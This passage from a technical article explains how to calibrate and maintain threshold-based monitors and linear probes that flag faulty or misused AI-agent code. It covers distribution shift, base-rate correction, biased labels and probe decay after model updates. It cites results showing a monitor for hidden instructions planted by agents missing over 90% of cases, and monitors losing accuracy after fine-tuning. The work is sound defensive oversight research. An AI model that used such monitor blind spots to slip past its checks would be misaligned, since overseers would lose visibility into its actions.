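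That contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because the AUC of 0.92 is for individual attempts, while the hit rate is for cases in which the agent made ten attempts at the same task. With 38 cases, the true hit rate could also be as high as 9%, but a monitor with that hit rate would still miss more than 90% of its targets and be of little use.

Fixing poor separation requires a better probe, or one trained for the part of the ROC curve the team will use. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to maximize the partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A separate attempt to do the same for a 5% false-alarm budget failed, lowering the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

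A threshold can also fail because the new cases come from a different population. For hidden instructions, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 sound test cases (19% to 20%). Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The agent, benchmark and software were the same; only the user tasks differed. A team that calibrates on one set of features and then builds another could easily see a shift of this size.

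The size of the mismatch also depended on what counted as one unit. When Gao counted only the first one, three or five attempts at each task and recalibrated each time, the combined monitor had a false-alarm rate of 11% to 12%. These checks came after the main result and used fewer sound cases.

### The same threshold on other code

Alfano and colleagues chose their misuse thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in their validation data, then applied the same thresholds to several kinds of benign material.

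| Benign material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All test sessions | 5.4% |
| Test sessions from their synthetic data | 2.5% |
| Test sessions from real deployments | 6.9% |
| Test sessions from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Test sessions from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.3% |
| Separate set of 3,217 coding sessions | 0.6% |
| Separate set of 750 security requests | 5.7% |

The 5.4% rate for all test sessions combines sources whose rates differ almost eightfold, so the threshold is less well calibrated than that figure suggests. The highest rate is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. The very low rate on coding sessions benefits the people using the agent, but it also suggests that someone monitoring only such sessions could lower the threshold and detect more misuse within the same budget.

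False-alarm rates can differ just as much between programming languages. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector of AI-written code, which is also a different task from finding faults. They set thresholds to flag 1% of human-written files in their development data, then applied them to 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. Four versions of the detector had overall false-alarm rates of 0.55% to 0.81%, but the rates for individual languages ranged from 0% to 4.3%.

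One version, which scored blocks of 16 lines, falsely flagged 0.13% of Python files, 2.2% of C files and 4.3% of Dart files. A C programmer would have had about 17 times as many false alarms per file as a Python programmer. The Dart figure comes from only 255 files, compared with 1,721 for C. Another version had its highest false-alarm rate on Objective-C and no false alarms on Dart, so a team can't use somebody else's detector to learn which languages will have high false-alarm rates on its own.

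Xu and colleagues also measured false alarms on blocks and lines, using thresholds chosen separately for those units. The detector wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of blocks and 17% of lines. They recommend separately calibrating any highlights that developers will see. A code alarm that first flags a change and then marks suspicious lines would likewise need separate calibration for the line marks.

Setting a separate threshold for each language requires enough sound changes in each. With twelve languages, a team would need at least 708 sound changes in total to have 95% confidence, for each language, that the false-alarm rate is within a 5% budget. A team with fewer sound changes could use one threshold and report the false-alarm rate by language, so that it at least notices if one group of developers is getting most of the false alarms.

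Moving from isolated functions to a full repository can be harder still. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared models' stated confidence that their code was secure with how often it was. The average gap was three to four times as large for repository tasks as for self-contained ones. Between 45% and 82% of the increase came from patches that didn't build, which the researchers counted as insecure, but the gap was still larger for patches that did build. The study measured stated confidence rather than probe scores, but its results are another reason to calibrate on the kind of code the alarm will check.

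### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

When faults become rarer, a threshold based on a false-alarm budget can stay the same as long as sound code still gets the same scores, but one based on a break-even probability needs to change because the probabilities are no longer accurate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes calibration for code tasks as aligning scores with observed correctness, so that a threshold corresponds to a predictable level of reliability.

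The base rate of errors can vary widely even for one model. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's solutions failed their tests on 15% of problems in an extended version of HumanEval and 76% of problems drawn from GitHub projects. Probabilities that were accurate on one set could be badly wrong on the other.

If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

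new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, the odds that a given change is faulty are multiplied by (1/99)/(1/19), or 0.19. A change that used to have a 10% chance of being faulty now has a 2.1% chance. That is below the break-even probability of 3.3%, so the change is no longer worth reviewing. The team can correct every score or raise the threshold on the uncorrected scores from 3.3% to 15%, which produces the same alarms.

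This correction assumes that the remaining faults resemble the old ones, which may not hold if a better model has stopped making the obvious mistakes. A more flexible method is Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve to recent labelled examples:

new probability = σ(a·s + c)

Here s is the probe's old value of w·h + b. If only the base rate changes, only c changes. Changing a makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. As long as a is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so Platt scaling can't make the probe better at telling faulty code from sound code.

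Gros and Devanbu warn that rescaling can make a useless score look well calibrated. If every change gets a probability of 5% and 5% of changes are faulty, the probabilities match the observed frequency but don't help anyone choose what to review. A team should also check how well the score separates faulty changes from correct ones, using a measure such as the Brier skill score or the hit rate at the chosen threshold.

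All of these methods need labels from a representative sample. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* notes that when researchers sample two classes unevenly, the class ratio in their data doesn't reflect the true ratio. A team creates this problem if it labels only code that triggered an alarm.

### What labels from flagged code leave out

Developers label flagged code as part of their ordinary work, by either finding a fault or dismissing the alarm. These labels cover only flagged code, so they don't measure how many faults the alarm missed.

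In the first example of 1,000 changes, the alarm caught 80 of 100 faults and raised 90 false alarms. If only the 170 flagged changes were labeled, the estimated base rate would be 47%, when the true rate is 10%. The estimated hit rate would be 100%, because the sample would include only faults that the alarm caught.

Suppose the probe then deteriorates, so that it catches 40 faults and raises 45 false alarms. Its precision is still 47%. The hit rate has halved, but the only change the team sees is half as many alarms, which it might take as a sign that its code has improved.

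Retraining the probe on these labels could make matters worse, because they would include no examples of the faults it had been missing. The team would also have no data on what would happen at a lower threshold.

A team can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes. In the example, 20 of the 830 unflagged changes are faulty, or 2.4%. Suppose a team with ten times as many changes reviews 300 of its 8,300 unflagged ones and finds seven faults. The true share is then probably between about 1% and 5%, which means 80 to 400 missed faults. If the alarm caught 800 faults, its hit rate could be anywhere from 67% to 91%. At ten minutes per review, this imprecise estimate takes 50 hours.

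*A strategy for validation of variables*, which concerns health records, gives a formula for planning such reviews. To show with high confidence that a proportion exceeds p₀ when the expected value is p, a team needs to review about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − p₀)²

The strategy applies this formula separately to flagged and unflagged records. If a team expects a precision of 47% and wants to rule out anything below 40%, it needs about 196 flagged changes. If it expects 97.6% of unflagged changes to be sound and wants to rule out anything below 95%, it needs about 134 unflagged changes. The second figure is optimistic, because a sample of that size would contain only about three faults and the formula works poorly with so few.

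A team can use its review time better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. For example, it could review 10% of the changes that narrowly missed an alarm and 1% of the other changes below the threshold. To estimate the total number of missed faults, it would count each fault found in the first group as 10 and each fault found in the second as 100. This gives more information about whether to lower the threshold, but a single fault in the second group can change the estimate considerably.

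Reviewers also miss faults, especially when faults are rare, so an audit will tend to overstate the hit rate. Mixing flagged and unflagged changes without labeling them would help, because reviewers may read a change less carefully if they know it raised no alarm. Later bug fixes can reveal some of the faults that reviewers still miss.

### Tracking precision, alarm counts and response times

Precision can fall because faults have become rarer or because sound code has started to score higher. The number of alarms helps distinguish the two. For example, an alarm might catch 57% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 10%.

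| | Alarms per 1,000 changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 102 | 56% |
| Base rate falls to 5% | 76 | 38% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 10% | 147 | 39% |

A team that watches only precision can hardly tell the last two cases apart. If the base rate has fallen, the probe is working as before, but the team may want to raise the threshold according to its cost rule. If the false-alarm rate has risen, the team needs new calibration data. Both can change at once, and the random sample of unflagged code is then the best way to separate the two effects.

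The team should also record how many alarms reviewers open, how long they take to open them, and how long they spend on false alarms. Responses can slow because reviewers are busy as well as because of alarm fatigue. The hospital studies had trouble separating the effect of alarms from that of a busy shift, and a development team has the same problem before a release. Comparing responses to alarms with responses to ordinary review requests in the same week would remove some of the effect of workload.

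### When the model changes

A probe depends on the hidden states of one particular model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models, then kept the probes fixed while the models changed. The probes detected safety-related properties of prompts, such as harmful requests and personal information, not code faults.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, 57% of the tests on personal-information probes showed a loss of that size, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that resembled them.

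Performance at strict thresholds fell more than the AUC suggested. For probes that detected high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUC was only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the median hit rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. A team that checks only the AUC after an update could miss a serious loss at the false-alarm rates it uses.

Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the hidden states. In a targeted test, Duan also repaired all 111 cases that needed repair by realigning the updated model's hidden states, without new labels. Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after fine-tuning. That seems sensible for code alarms too, though nobody has shown that the same repair works for them.

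These updates kept the model's architecture. Switching to a different model will usually require a new probe, since the hidden states may differ in length and there is no reason to expect the old weights to fit them. If the team uses a separate reviewer model to read the code, the probe can stay the same when the code generator changes. The threshold still needs checking, because the new generator may make different mistakes and write correct code in a different style.

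Repeated recalibration weakens the original guarantee. Each new threshold has up to a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, so over twelve independent monthly recalibrations the chance that at least one exceeds it could reach 46%. Recalibrating after a model change or a clear shift in alarm counts makes more sense than recalibrating every month.

Immediately after a switch, the team can check without labels whether the share of changes above the threshold has changed, although a difference could come from either the code or the probe. Certifying a new threshold for a 5% budget requires at least 59 sound changes from the new model. With a base rate of 10%, the team would have to review about 66 changes to find them, which would take 11 hours at ten minutes each.
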